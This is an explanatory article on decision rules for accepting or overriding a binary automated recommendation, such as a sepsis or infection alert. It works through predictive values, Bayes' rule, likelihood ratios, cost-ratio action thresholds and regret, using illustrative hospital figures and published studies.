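# When to accept and when to override an automated recommendation: decision rules based on the expected cost of errors

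## What does an AI recommendation tell the person who must decide?

Many automated systems recommend one of two actions and leave the decision to a person. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, give smoke alarms, collision warnings in cars, alarms in intensive care and alerts on production lines as examples. The user of such a system, or aid, can follow its recommendation or override it by taking the other action. One rule for deciding which to do compares the probability that the recommendation is wrong with the costs of the errors the user might make. This section covers the probability.

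For example, a hospital might use an aid that reads a patient's records and reports whether the patient has a serious infection. A doctor then decides whether to start treatment. The infection is the condition, meaning what the aid looks for, and each patient either has it or does not. A positive recommendation means "infected, treat"; a negative one means "not infected, do not treat". All the figures for this hospital are illustrative round numbers.

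A doctor who leaves an infected patient untreated makes an error called a miss, and one who treats a patient with no infection makes an error called a false alarm. Both terms describe what the doctor does, so following and overriding the aid each carry a risk. Following a positive recommendation risks a false alarm, and overriding it risks a miss. With a negative recommendation, the risks are reversed. Ordering another blood test before deciding is a check, which neither follows nor overrides the aid.

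Three numbers determine how often the aid is wrong. The base rate is the share of all patients who have the infection. Sensitivity is the share of infected patients for whom the aid gives a positive recommendation, and specificity is the share of uninfected patients for whom it gives a negative one. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

### Counting a thousand patients

Among 1,000 patients on a general ward where the base rate is 10%, 100 have the infection and 900 do not. The aid flags 90 of the infected patients and misses the other 10. It correctly gives a negative for 810 of the uninfected patients and wrongly flags the other 90. The doctor therefore sees 180 positive recommendations, 90 of them wrong, and 820 negative recommendations, 10 of them wrong.

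Suppose a different unit uses the same aid but admits only patients whom another doctor already suspects of having the infection, and half of them have it. The counts will then be different.

| Per 1,000 patients | General ward (base rate 10%) | Referral unit (base rate 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct positives | 90 | 450 |
| Wrong positives | 90 | 50 |
| Correct negatives | 810 | 450 |
| Wrong negatives | 10 | 50 |
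| Chance that a positive is correct | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that a negative is wrong | 1.2% | 10% |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that a positive recommendation is correct, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the probability that a negative one is correct. The doctor wants to know the posterior error probability, which is the probability that the recommendation is wrong given everything known about the case. When the doctor knows only the base rate and the recommendation, this probability equals 1 − PPV for a positive recommendation and 1 − NPV for a negative one.

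The formulas do the same counting with proportions in place of patients. The share of all patients who are infected and flagged is the base rate times the sensitivity. The share who are uninfected and flagged is (1 − base rate) times (1 − specificity). PPV is the infected part of the flagged group divided by the whole of it, and NPV follows in the same way from the group with negatives. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Statistics Notes*, give both:

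PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

NPV = [specificity × (1 − base rate)] / [(1 − sensitivity) × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate)]

On the general ward the PPV is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5, and the NPV is 0.81 / (0.01 + 0.81) = 0.988. Both calculations apply Bayes' rule, which updates a probability using new evidence. The base rate is the prior probability of infection, before the recommendation. A positive recommendation raises that probability to the PPV, and a negative one lowers it to 1 − NPV.

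Many trained people misjudge the PPV when they work from percentages. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) describes asking 160 gynaecologists how likely a woman with a positive screening test was to have breast cancer. The base rate was 1%, the sensitivity 90%, and 9% of healthy women tested positive. Of every 98 women who test positive, about nine have cancer, so the PPV is roughly 9%. Yet 60% of the doctors put it between 80% and 90%, apparently confusing it with the sensitivity, which is how often a woman with cancer tests positive. Counts reduce such errors but don't eliminate them. In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 1998), physicians estimated PPVs correctly in 10% of cases when they read probabilities and in 46% when they read the same information as counts.

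### Why "90% accurate" does not settle how far to trust one recommendation

Accuracy is the share of all recommendations that are correct. In the example it is 90% on the general ward (90 + 810 out of 1,000) and 90% in the referral unit (450 + 450). Eisenberg (1995), in *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decisionmaking*, shows that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, accuracy is the same at every base rate. A hospital could truthfully describe the aid as 90% accurate in both places. A doctor who took that to mean that a positive is 90% likely to be right would be correct in the unit but badly wrong on the ward.

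Accuracy is an average over positive and negative recommendations. On the general ward, 18% of recommendations are positive and half of those are wrong, which makes 9 errors per 100 patients. The other 82% are negative and 1.2% of those are wrong, which adds about 1 more. The overall error rate is therefore 10%, but no individual recommendation has a 10% chance of being wrong.

On the ward, the aid's positives are wrong more often than its negatives because there are nine times as many uninfected patients as infected ones. Wrong positives come only from the uninfected group and wrong negatives only from the infected group. The aid errs on 10% of each group, so it produces nine times as many wrong positives as wrong negatives. It also gives far fewer positives overall, so 90 of its 180 positives are wrong, compared with 10 of its 820 negatives. Positives and negatives are equally likely to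 be wrong only in special cases, such as the referral unit, where the infected and uninfected groups are the same size and the aid errs equally often on each.

High accuracy also doesn't show that an aid is useful. A system that called every patient on the general ward negative would also be right 90% of the time, but it would never find an infection. Eisenberg compares two more realistic tests at a base rate of 20%. One has 90% sensitivity and 50% specificity, which gives an accuracy of only 58%. The other has 50% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which gives an accuracy of 82%. But the less accurate test has an NPV of 95%, against 89% for the other, so a doctor who mainly wants to trust negative results should prefer it.

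A high NPV can also be misleading. Eisenberg notes that at a base rate of 10%, a test with 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity still has an NPV of 90%. Its negatives are usually right because most patients are healthy, but the test is no better than a coin toss, so a negative result leaves the probability of disease at 10%. It is more useful to compare the probability before the recommendation with the probability after it. On the general ward, a negative from the hospital aid lowers the probability of infection from 10% to 1.2%.

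Current AI tools show the same pattern. Haverkamp, Hindricks and Strodthoff (2026), in *KI-gestützte EKG-Diagnostik*, examine an algorithm that reads normal-looking heart tracings for signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Its sensitivity is 79% and its specificity 79.5%. In the original study population, where 8.4% had the condition, the PPV is 26%. Among 50-year-olds in general, with a base rate of about 0.5%, it falls to 1.9%, so four of every 208 people with a positive result have the condition. In that group, a person with a negative result has about a 0.13% probability of having it.

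The hospital aid closely resembles a real system, the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed its second version through 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems, where 2.2% to 7.1% of encounters involved sepsis. They set the alert level at each site so that the model caught 60% of the cases. Between 74% and 87% of the positives were then wrong. Only about 1% to 3% of the negatives were wrong, although the model missed 40% of the sepsis cases. The true error rates may be somewhat higher, because staff were already seeing the alerts, and an alert can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

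### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of infection are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing that evidence when the infection is present divided by the probability of seeing it when the infection is absent. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

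The likelihood ratio for a positive recommendation is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which for the hospital aid is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. For a negative recommendation it is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, or 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9. A positive therefore multiplies the odds of infection by 9, and a negative divides them by 9. On the general ward, where the odds start at 1 to 9, a positive raises them to 1 to 1 (a 50% probability) and a negative lowers them to 1 to 81 (1.2%). In the referral unit, where the odds start at 1 to 1, a positive raises them to 9 to 1 (90%) and a negative lowers them to 1 to 9 (10%).

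In this form the two ingredients come apart. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the aid's evidence, and the starting odds hold whatever the doctor knew already. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, report a convention that ratios above 10 or below 0.1 count as strong evidence in most circumstances, so the hospital aid falls just short in both directions. Even strong evidence can leave plenty of doubt. In their example, a history of heavy smoking has a likelihood ratio of about 20 for obstructive airway disease, and it raises a probability of 10% to 69%. (Deeks and Altman add that reducing a graded result to a bare yes or no can throw information away, which matters for aids that also show a score.)

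The starting odds should be the individual patient's, which may be far from the ward average. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer on probability for physicians, works through the exercise test for coronary artery disease, which has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 85%. A man with typical chest pain, closely linked to exertion, has a 90% probability of the disease before any test. An abnormal result raises this to 98%. A normal result lowers it only to 76%, so about three in four such men with a normal result have the disease. Similarly, if the doctor's other evidence put the probability of infection above 90%, a negative recommendation from the hospital aid would be more likely wrong than right. The same would be true of a positive one if that probability were below 10%.

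### How far the aid's figures carry over

All of this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one group of patients to another. Eisenberg regards them as relatively stable, and Botzer and colleagues treat them as fixed properties of a detector as long as the signals and the background noise remain the same. But *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* mentions that a test may catch fewer cases when a disease is at an early stage, and recommends measuring its performance separately in different groups of patients.

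In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the sepsis model in 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. Overall, sensitivity was 62% and specificity 87.6%, at a base rate of 3.3%. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%). If the overall sensitivity and specificity applied to both groups, Bayes' rule would give a PPV of about 27% for the older patients and about 3% for the younger. The observed PPVs were 13.7% for the older patients and 22.9% for the younger. Specificity was 67.8% in the older group and 99.2% in the younger, and this difference more than cancelled the effect of the base rate. A doctor who adjusted for the base rate alone would have trusted the alerts more for older patients, even though those alerts were less often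 correct. The youngest group had only 54 cases of sepsis, so its figures are rough, but the drop in specificity among older patients rests on thousands of patients.

The share of positives that are correct also depends on how the predicted condition is defined. When Tuttle and colleagues counted each hospitalization once, 14.5% of positives were correct. When they checked each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the figure dropped to about 4%. Sepsis at some point during the stay and sepsis by this evening have different base rates, so the doctor needs the error probability for whichever outcome bears on the treatment.

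Suppose, though, that the doctor on the general ward knows that a patient with a positive recommendation has a 50% chance of infection. Always following the aid produces 90 false alarms and 10 misses per 1,000 patients. Overriding every positive and treating nobody produces no false alarms and 100 misses. Both policies make 100 errors, so the doctor cannot choose between them on accuracy. Botzer and colleagues' formula for responding to an alert combines the PPV with a value for each possible outcome. The doctor still lacks those values, and so does not know how much worse it is to leave an infected patient untreated than to treat a patient who has no infection.

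## How do the costs of errors set the probability at which to act?

To choose between following the aid and treating nobody on the general ward, the doctor has to decide how bad each error is. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, begin by giving a cost to each of the four combinations of what the doctor does and whether the patient has the disease. A cost can include anything that counts against an outcome, such as illness, side effects or money. Suppose the doctor settles on these figures, in arbitrary units:

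| | Infection present | Infection absent |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 40 | 5 |
| Do not treat | 140 (miss) | 0 |

Treating an infected patient still costs 40, because the patient has to recover from the infection. Treating an uninfected patient is a false alarm and costs 5, for the side effects of an unnecessary drug.

### Deriving the action threshold

Let p be the probability that the patient has the infection, given the recommendation and everything else the doctor knows. The expected cost of an action is its average cost over many patients with the same p:

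Expected cost of treating = 40p + 5(1 − p)

Expected cost of not treating = 140p + 0(1 − p)

If p is close to 0, not treating is cheaper, and if p is close to 1, treating is cheaper. Somewhere between, the two cost the same. Setting them equal and subtracting 40p from both sides gives:

100p = 5(1 − p)

So p = 5/105, or 4.8%, which is the action threshold, t. The doctor should treat only patients whose probability of infection is above 4.8%.

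The 100 in the equation is the net cost of a miss, which is the difference between leaving an infected patient untreated (140) and treating that patient (40). The 5 is the net cost of a false alarm, the difference between treating an uninfected patient (5) and leaving that patient alone (0). Dividing the first of these net costs by the second gives the cost ratio, R, which is 20 here. For any set of costs, the two actions are equally good when:

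p × (net cost of a miss) = (1 − p) × (net cost of a false alarm)

Dividing both sides by the net cost of a false alarm gives pR = 1 − p, and therefore:

t = 1 / (1 + R)

The costs have to be net because the doctor can only affect the difference between outcomes. An infected patient bears a cost of at least 40 whatever the doctor does, so the 40 can't be a reason for or against treatment. A doctor who forgot to subtract the 40 would use a ratio of 140/5 = 28 and a threshold of 3.4%, and would treat some patients who are better off untreated.

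These costs also distinguish the two policies on the general ward. Following the aid produces 90 false alarms and 10 misses, for a net cost of 90 × 5 + 10 × 100 = 1,450. Treating nobody produces 100 misses, for a net cost of 10,000. Treating everybody would produce 900 false alarms, for a net cost of 4,500, so following the aid has the lowest net cost of the three.

### Pauker and Kassirer's therapeutic threshold

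Medicine has had this rule since Pauker and Kassirer (1975), in *Therapeutic decision making*, proposed a "therapeutic threshold" for patients whose diagnosis remains uncertain after all appropriate tests. If the probability of disease is above the threshold, the doctor should treat, and if it is below, the doctor should withhold treatment. Their formula uses benefits and harms:

P = 1 / (1 + B/H)

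B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. A doctor who fails to treat a patient with the disease loses B, so B is the net cost of a miss. H is the net cost of a false alarm. B/H is therefore the same quantity as R, and P is the same threshold as t. In the hospital example, B is 100 and H is 5. (A later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds two thresholds for deciding whether to run another test first.)

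The rule is often easier to use with odds. The doctor should act when the odds of the condition, p/(1 − p), are greater than 1/R. Since new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, this is the same as acting when:

starting odds × likelihood ratio × R > 1

On the general ward the starting odds are 1/9. After a positive recommendation, the product is 1/9 × 9 × 20 = 20, so the doctor should treat. After a negative one, it is 1/9 × 1/9 × 20, or about 0.25, so the doctor should not treat. Because the stakes are a separate factor, two doctors can disagree about them and still agree on the probability of infection.

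Nixon and colleagues think clinicians have rarely adopted the 1975 method because it requires them to put figures on all four costs in advance. Their alternative starts from the probability p and uses the odds form to find how large R must be to justify acting, which is (1 − p)/p. If a patient has a 20% probability of disease, acting is justified only if a miss is at least four times as costly as a false alarm.

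Nixon and colleagues' main example is a healthy 35-year-old woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms. She has about a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection, so antibiotics make sense only if undertreating her is at least 16 times as bad as overtreating her. They suggest asking whether it is separately for her health, for public health (where antibiotic resistance matters) and for money. If the answers agree, the doctor doesn't need to know exactly how bad each error is. If they conflict, the doctor still has to weigh these different concerns against each other, and the odds form doesn't help with that.

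### Two ceilings on the chance of error

The threshold depends heavily on R. At R = 20, it is 1/21, or 4.8%. At R = 1, a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and the threshold is 50%. The doctor then goes with whichever state is more likely. This is the only ratio at which minimising cost is the same as minimising the number of errors. At R = 1/20, a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 0.05), or 95.2%. This ratio might apply to a dangerous operation for a slow-growing condition that would do little harm untreated.

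An aid's user usually wants to know whether a particular recommendation is safe to accept, and the threshold t can also be used to decide this. If a positive recommendation has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that the condition is present is 1 − e. The user should act if 1 − e is greater than t, so e must be less than 1 − t, which equals R/(1 + R). If a negative recommendation has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that the condition is present is e. The user should accept the recommendation if e is less than t, which equals 1/(1 + R).

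| Cost ratio (R) | Action threshold | Accept a positive if its chance of being wrong is below | Accept a negative if its chance of being wrong is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1/20 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 95.2% |

The two ceilings always add up to 100% because they are the same point on the probability scale measured from opposite ends. Raising the ceiling for wrong positives therefore lowers the ceiling for wrong negatives by the same amount. At R = 20, a doctor should accept a positive that has a 60% chance of being wrong and override a negative that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and so treat both patients. Unequal costs can thus justify overriding an aid in only one direction.

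On the general ward, both positive and negative recommendations are worth accepting at R = 20. Positives are wrong 50% of the time, below the limit of 95.2%, and negatives are wrong 1.2% of the time, below the limit of 4.8%.

### When the condition is the event that treatment prevents

The derivation assumes that the four costs stay the same when p changes. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues show in *The threshold model revisited* (2018) that this assumption often fails. Sometimes the "disease" is a future event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot. The risk of the event can then enter the calculation twice, once as p and again in the cost of a miss.

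One example is a trial of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents clotting. The patients had already had a clot in a deep vein or a lung and had finished 6 to 12 months of treatment. Over the next 6 to 12 months, 7.1% of those on placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% of those on the drug. Per 100 patients, the drug therefore prevented 5.8 clots, a relative reduction of about 81%, but caused 4.8 extra bleeds. Suppose a bleed is as bad as a clot.

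With these figures, the 1975 formula gives a treatment threshold of about 83%. The net benefit of treatment is 5.8 clots prevented minus 4.8 bleeds caused, or 1.0, and the net harm to someone without the disease is 4.8, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 1.0/4.8). Using the gross benefit of 5.8 instead of the net benefit would lower the threshold to 45%. If "disease" means another clot, the formula seems to imply that a doctor should prescribe the drug only to patients with at least an 83% chance of having one. Djulbegovic and colleagues call this implausible and point out that no guideline panel recommends it.

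The mistake is multiplying the benefit figure by the probability of another clot, which counts that risk twice. The drug prevents only 5.8 clots per 100 patients because most of those patients would not have had another clot even without the drug, so the figure already includes the 7.1% risk.

Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this by treating the disease as the tendency to form clots, which is certain in anyone who has already had one. They set the probability of disease to 1 and ask how high the risk of another clot must be before treatment is worthwhile. The drug removes 81% of that risk, so its benefit exceeds its harm when:

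risk without treatment > harm of treatment / relative risk reduction

This gives 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. The average patient in the trial, at 7.1%, was just above it.

The two thresholds are consistent, since 83% of 7.1% is 5.9%. The 83% applies to the probability that a patient has the tendency to form clots, and the 5.9% applies to the risk that a clot will form. A typical trial patient exceeds both. The error is to compare the risk of a clot with the threshold for the tendency. The same error is easy to make with aids that predict events, such as the sepsis models. If p is the chance that sepsis will develop, the cost of a miss should be the harm that treatment would have prevented in a patient who does develop it. That cost should not be reduced again to account for patients who never would.

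The 5.9% threshold also depends on which bleeds count. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe the 4.8% as major bleeding, but it matches the increase in all clinically relevant bleeding, from 1.2% to 6.0%. Major bleeding occurred in only 0.7% of patients on the drug and in none on placebo. Counting only major bleeds would bring the threshold below 1%.

The threshold also depends on the patient's values. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite evidence that most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. For a patient who considers a clot 22 times as bad as a bleed, the threshold is 0.3%. They argue that thresholds adjusted for patients' values agree well with clinical guidelines, which class the risk of another clot as low at 3%, intermediate at 15% and high at 30%. But the guideline figures cover five years and the trial covered 6 to 12 months,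 so the agreement is weak evidence that doctors are following the rule.

### Should regret count?

Other critics question whether expected cost is the right thing to minimise. People also care about regret, the feeling of discovering that a different choice would have been better. Hozo and Djulbegovic (2008) argue in *When Is Diagnostic Testing Inappropriate or Irrational* that doctors who depart from the expected-cost rule when ordering tests are not irrational. Once the model includes how much regret each doctor can tolerate, it may be rational in the same clinical situation for one doctor to do nothing, another to order a test and a third to treat.

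Departures from the rule don't by themselves support this objection. *How do physicians decide to treat* compares them with errors in long multiplication, where people who get the wrong answer usually accept the right one when they see it on a calculator. Supporting the objection would take evidence that some people understand what the rule recommends and still want something else.

One reply is that regret, on a natural definition, does not change the threshold. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, define regret as the difference in value between the outcome of the action taken and the outcome of the best action in hindsight. A correct decision brings no regret, a miss brings regret equal to B, and a false alarm brings regret equal to H. Minimising expected regret therefore gives the same threshold, 1/(1 + B/H).

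On this view, asking about regret can reveal someone's cost ratio. Tsalatsanis and colleagues ask a doctor to rate, from 0 to 100, the regret of failing to give a necessary treatment and the regret of giving an unnecessary one. Ratings of 60 and 30 give a ratio R of 2 and a threshold of 33%. Their paper originally stated that a doctor who would feel no regret about unnecessary treatment has a threshold of 100%. Van den Ende, Koole and Tsalatsanis (2011) corrected this to zero in *Correction of interpretation of equation 1*, because if treatment does no harm, R is infinite and the slightest suspicion of disease justifies treatment. Their example is malaria in developing countries, where it is often fatal without treatment and the drugs are cheap and have almost no side effects.

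This reply works only if regret is proportional to the loss. In *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions*, Fujii and Osaki (2018) assume that large losses cause disproportionately strong regret and that people also enjoy having made the right choice. In their example, correct treatment is worth 0.45 to a sick person and unnecessary treatment costs a healthy person 0.2. Without regret, the threshold is 0.2/0.65, or 31%. They then set regret proportional to the cube of the loss, so a miss causes about 11 times as much regret as a false alarm, although the loss is only 2.25 times as large. If regret has a weight of 3, the threshold falls to about 20%. A patient with a 25% chance of serious illness would then accept treatment, but would decline it under the 31% threshold.

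With regret included, the threshold is still 1/(1 + R), but the cost ratio R rises from 2.25 to about 4. Nobody knows how much regret actually changes this ratio, and Fujii and Osaki say that the field has no agreed formula for how regret grows with loss. They also note that with more than two options, their version of regret can lead people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This could be a problem when a doctor can order another test as well as treat or not treat.

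The prospect of regret can also raise the threshold. In experiments by Ritov and Baron, people accepted less risk from a vaccine when they expected to find out what had happened after the decision. Fujii and Osaki's model instead predicts that regret leads to more treatment whenever the benefit of treating the sick exceeds the harm of treating the healthy. The model doesn't allow for the possibility that people feel worse about harm they caused by acting than about equal harm they allowed.

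Tsalatsanis and colleagues' notion of acceptable regret departs further from the rule. A doctor separately states the highest tolerable share of unnecessary treatments and of missed treatments, and the two limits need not add up to 100%. A doctor who could tolerate 50% unnecessary treatments and 5% missed treatments would be comfortable treating when the probability of disease is above 50% and not treating when it is below 5%. Between those figures, the doctor would be uncomfortable with either choice but would still have to make one, whereas the expected-cost rule gives an answer at every probability.

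Even if regret affects doctors' decisions, it may not be a good reason for them. *Anticipated Regret, the Availability Heuristic and Malpractice Fear among Pediatricians* (Sox, Doctor and Christakis, 2005) asked US paediatricians about a one-year-old with a fever. The regret the paediatricians expected to feel was associated with fear of malpractice suits and with memories of bad cases, neither of which changes how much a missed infection would harm the child. The patient's own regret has a stronger claim to count because it might make the patient's life worse. If it does, the doctor could add it to the table of four costs like any other harm. But *Will I Regret This?* (2026), a philosophical article, argues that we don't clearly understand how regret affects wellbeing, so the doctor would have little basis for choosing a figure.

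## When do unequal stakes justify overriding an accurate aid in one direction only?

A doctor on the general ward who regards a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm should accept the aid's recommendation, whether it is positive or negative. In the referral unit, the same doctor with the same aid and cost ratio should override a negative recommendation and treat, even though the aid is right about 90% of patients. Half the patients there have the infection, so a patient with a negative recommendation still has a 10% chance of it, which is above the action threshold of 4.8%.

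This assumes that the doctor knows only the recommendation, the base rate and the costs. Any further evidence about the patient would change the probability of infection. Without it, that probability is either the PPV, after a positive recommendation, or 1 − NPV, after a negative one. The right decision depends on where the action threshold, t, lies relative to these two values.

| Where the threshold lies | After a positive | After a negative | Policy |
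|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 − NPV and PPV | Act | Do not act | Follow both recommendations |
| Below both | Act | Act | Act always, overriding every negative |
| Above both | Do not act | Do not act | Never act, overriding every positive |

In the referral unit, the probability of disease is 10% after a negative and 90% after a positive. A doctor with a cost ratio (R) of 1 has a threshold of 50% and should follow both recommendations. At R = 20 the threshold is 4.8%, and the doctor should treat everyone. At R = 1/20 it is 95.2%, and the doctor should treat nobody, even though nine in ten positives are correct. The override applies to every negative or every positive because the doctor can't distinguish between patients with the same result.

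### Why the overrides never run both ways

A doctor who overrode the aid in both directions would treat patients with negative results and leave patients with positive results untreated. Treating after a negative result requires t to be below 1 − NPV, while not treating after a positive result requires t to be above the PPV. Both conditions can hold only if 1 − NPV is greater than the PPV, meaning infection is more common among patients with negative results than among those with positive results.

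No informative aid produces that result. An aid is informative if it gives positives more often to infected patients than to uninfected ones, so that sensitivity is greater than 1 − specificity. The likelihood ratio of a positive, sensitivity / (1 − specificity), is then above 1, and a positive raises the odds of infection. It also follows that 1 − sensitivity is less than specificity, so the likelihood ratio of a negative is below 1, and a negative lowers the odds. Both changes start from the base rate, and therefore:

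1 − NPV < base rate < PPV

Since 1 − NPV is always smaller than the PPV, no threshold can be both below 1 − NPV and above the PPV. On the general ward, the three quantities in the inequality are 1.2%, 10% and 50%.

If sensitivity equals 1 − specificity, the aid is no better than chance. The probability of disease is then the base rate whether the result is positive or negative, so the doctor should treat everyone or nobody. If sensitivity is lower than 1 − specificity, the aid's labels are reversed, and swapping them makes it better than chance.

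The inequality also shows which recommendations can be worth overriding. Without an aid, the doctor would treat everyone if the base rate were above t and nobody if it were below. When the base rate is above t, the PPV is too, so the doctor should accept every positive, and only negatives can be worth overriding. When the base rate is below t, only positives can be worth overriding. A justified override therefore always means doing what the doctor would have done without the aid.

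The proof covers patients who share a base rate and a cost ratio. A doctor whose patients have different stakes can rightly override in both directions. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm for a frail patient on the general ward, the threshold is 1%, so the doctor should treat even after a negative. Another patient might react so badly to the drug that a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss. The threshold is then 67%, so the doctor should not treat even after a positive, because the chance of infection is only 50%.

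Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows that following a clinical prediction model is better than treating nobody exactly when the model's positive predictive value is above the threshold. Following the model is better than treating everyone exactly when the share of patients with the condition, among those the model calls negative, is below the threshold. This second comparison depends only on the patients the model calls negative because they are the only ones the two policies treat differently.

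One of Hoessly's examples uses records of seriously ill hospital patients. A model based only on age and blood pressure did worse than treating everyone at thresholds between roughly 10% and 23%. The patients it placed below the threshold had the event at a rate above the threshold. A model with more predictors mostly avoided this. Hoessly interprets such a failure as poor calibration, a mismatch between predicted and observed risks, and notes that recalibrating a model is often easier than building a better one. In his setting the model's cutoff moves with the threshold. An aid with a fixed cutoff, like the one in the referral unit, can fail the same test just because its cutoff doesn't suit the stakes. Hoessly also warns that observed rates vary by chance, so a small gap between a rate and the threshold is weak evidence.

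### Lower cost with lower accuracy

The table compares the costs of the three policies per 1,000 patients at R = 20, with a false alarm costing 1 and a miss costing 20.

| Policy | General ward: cost | General ward: accuracy | Referral unit: cost | Referral unit: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the aid | 290 | 90% | 1,050 | 90% |
| Treat everyone | 900 | 10% | 500 | 50% |
| Treat nobody | 2,000 | 90% | 10,000 | 50% |

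In the referral unit, overriding every negative roughly halves the cost, from 1,050 to 500, while accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. The aid gives 500 patients a negative, and 50 of them have the infection. Leaving all 500 untreated costs 50 × 20 = 1,000. Treating them all costs 450, because 450 receive a drug they don't need. The override adds 450 errors and prevents only 50, but it is worthwhile because missing an infection is 20 times as bad as giving an unneeded drug.

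The same override would be a mistake on the general ward. The aid gives 820 patients a negative result, and only 10 of them have the infection. Treating all 820 would cost 810, compared with 200 for leaving them untreated.

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) gives a hypothetical example in which a surgeon must decide whether to remove the lymph nodes near a tumour. Removing them does relatively little harm, but leaving cancer in them leads to a recurrence. The cancer has spread to the nodes in 20% of patients. The surgeon would remove the nodes if the risk of spread were above 5%, which implies that missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as removing healthy nodes. One test has 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so it is right about 86% of patients. The other has 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity and is right about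 only 59%.

In the units used above, following the more accurate test leads to a loss of 1,940 per 1,000 patients, compared with 800 for removing everyone's lymph nodes and 590 for following the less accurate test. Of the patients who test negative on the more accurate test, 11.6% have cancer in the nodes, so the surgeon should override all its negatives. Only 2.4% of those who test negative on the less accurate test have cancer in the nodes, and the surgeon should follow both its positive and negative results.

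Assel and colleagues use this case to criticise the Brier score, a common measure of predictions that averages the squared difference between each predicted probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. The test with 86% accuracy gets the better Brier score, and treating everyone (0.80) scores far worse than treating nobody (0.20). They recommend net benefit instead, which is the share of patients correctly treated minus 1/R times the share wrongly treated. Net benefit ranks the three policies in the same order as the costs above. This isn't independent support for the expected-cost rule, because net benefit includes the cost ratio. But it shows that a measure without the cost ratio can give the wrong test a better score.

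### Break-even cost ratios

As in Nixon and colleagues' method, the doctor doesn't need an exact figure for R, only to know whether it is above or below the value at which an override becomes worthwhile. The doctor should override negatives when 1 − NPV is greater than 1/(1 + R). Rearranging gives:

Override every negative if R > NPV / (1 − NPV)

Similarly, the doctor should override positives when the PPV is less than 1/(1 + R), which gives:

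Override every positive if R < (1 − PPV) / PPV

The break-even ratio for each group is the number of uninfected patients per infected patient. Among the negatives on the general ward, 810 patients are uninfected and 10 are infected, a ratio of 81 to 1. Treating all 820 means 81 unnecessary treatments for every miss avoided, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 81 times as bad as a false alarm.

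| | General ward | Referral unit |
|---|---|---|
| Override every positive if R is below | 1 | 1/9 |
| Follow both recommendations if R is between | 1 and 81 | 1/9 and 9 |
| Override every negative if R is above | 81 | 9 |

A doctor on the ward who knows only that R is between 5 and 50 can follow the aid without estimating R more precisely. In the referral unit, that range is too wide to decide whether to follow the aid, because it includes the break-even ratio of 9.

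In both places the upper limit is 81 times the lower one. This factor is the likelihood ratio of a positive result divided by that of a negative result, 9 / (1/9), so it depends only on the aid's sensitivity and specificity. A change in the base rate moves both limits up or down but leaves the ratio between them the same.

A test result sometimes cannot change the decision, as with the exercise test for coronary artery disease described in *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*. After a normal result, a man with typical chest pain still has a 76% probability of disease, so the break-even ratio is 0.24/0.76, or about 0.32. His doctor should therefore treat him unless unnecessary treatment is more than three times as bad as leaving the disease untreated. According to the chapter, most physicians would start drug treatment at a probability well below 76%, so they would treat him whatever the result.

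The same test can change the treatment decision for a different patient. According to the chapter, about two-thirds of men with atypical chest pain, which exertion triggers less predictably, have the disease. With the test's usual sensitivity and specificity, a normal result lowers that probability to about 41%. A doctor who considered the two errors equally bad would then withhold treatment from a man with atypical pain but still treat the man with typical pain.

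### What a better aid changes

As an aid improves, the stakes must be more unequal to justify an override. If its NPV is 99.9%, only one negative in 1,000 is wrong, and a doctor should override negatives only if a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm. In many real decisions, the stakes are much less unequal. For example, some patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung are allergic to the contrast agents used in the definitive scan. The chapter reports that many physicians would start anticoagulant drugs in such a patient if the chance of a clot were as low as 5% to 10%. This implies that they consider a miss 9 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so they could accept a negative from any aid with an NPV above 95%.

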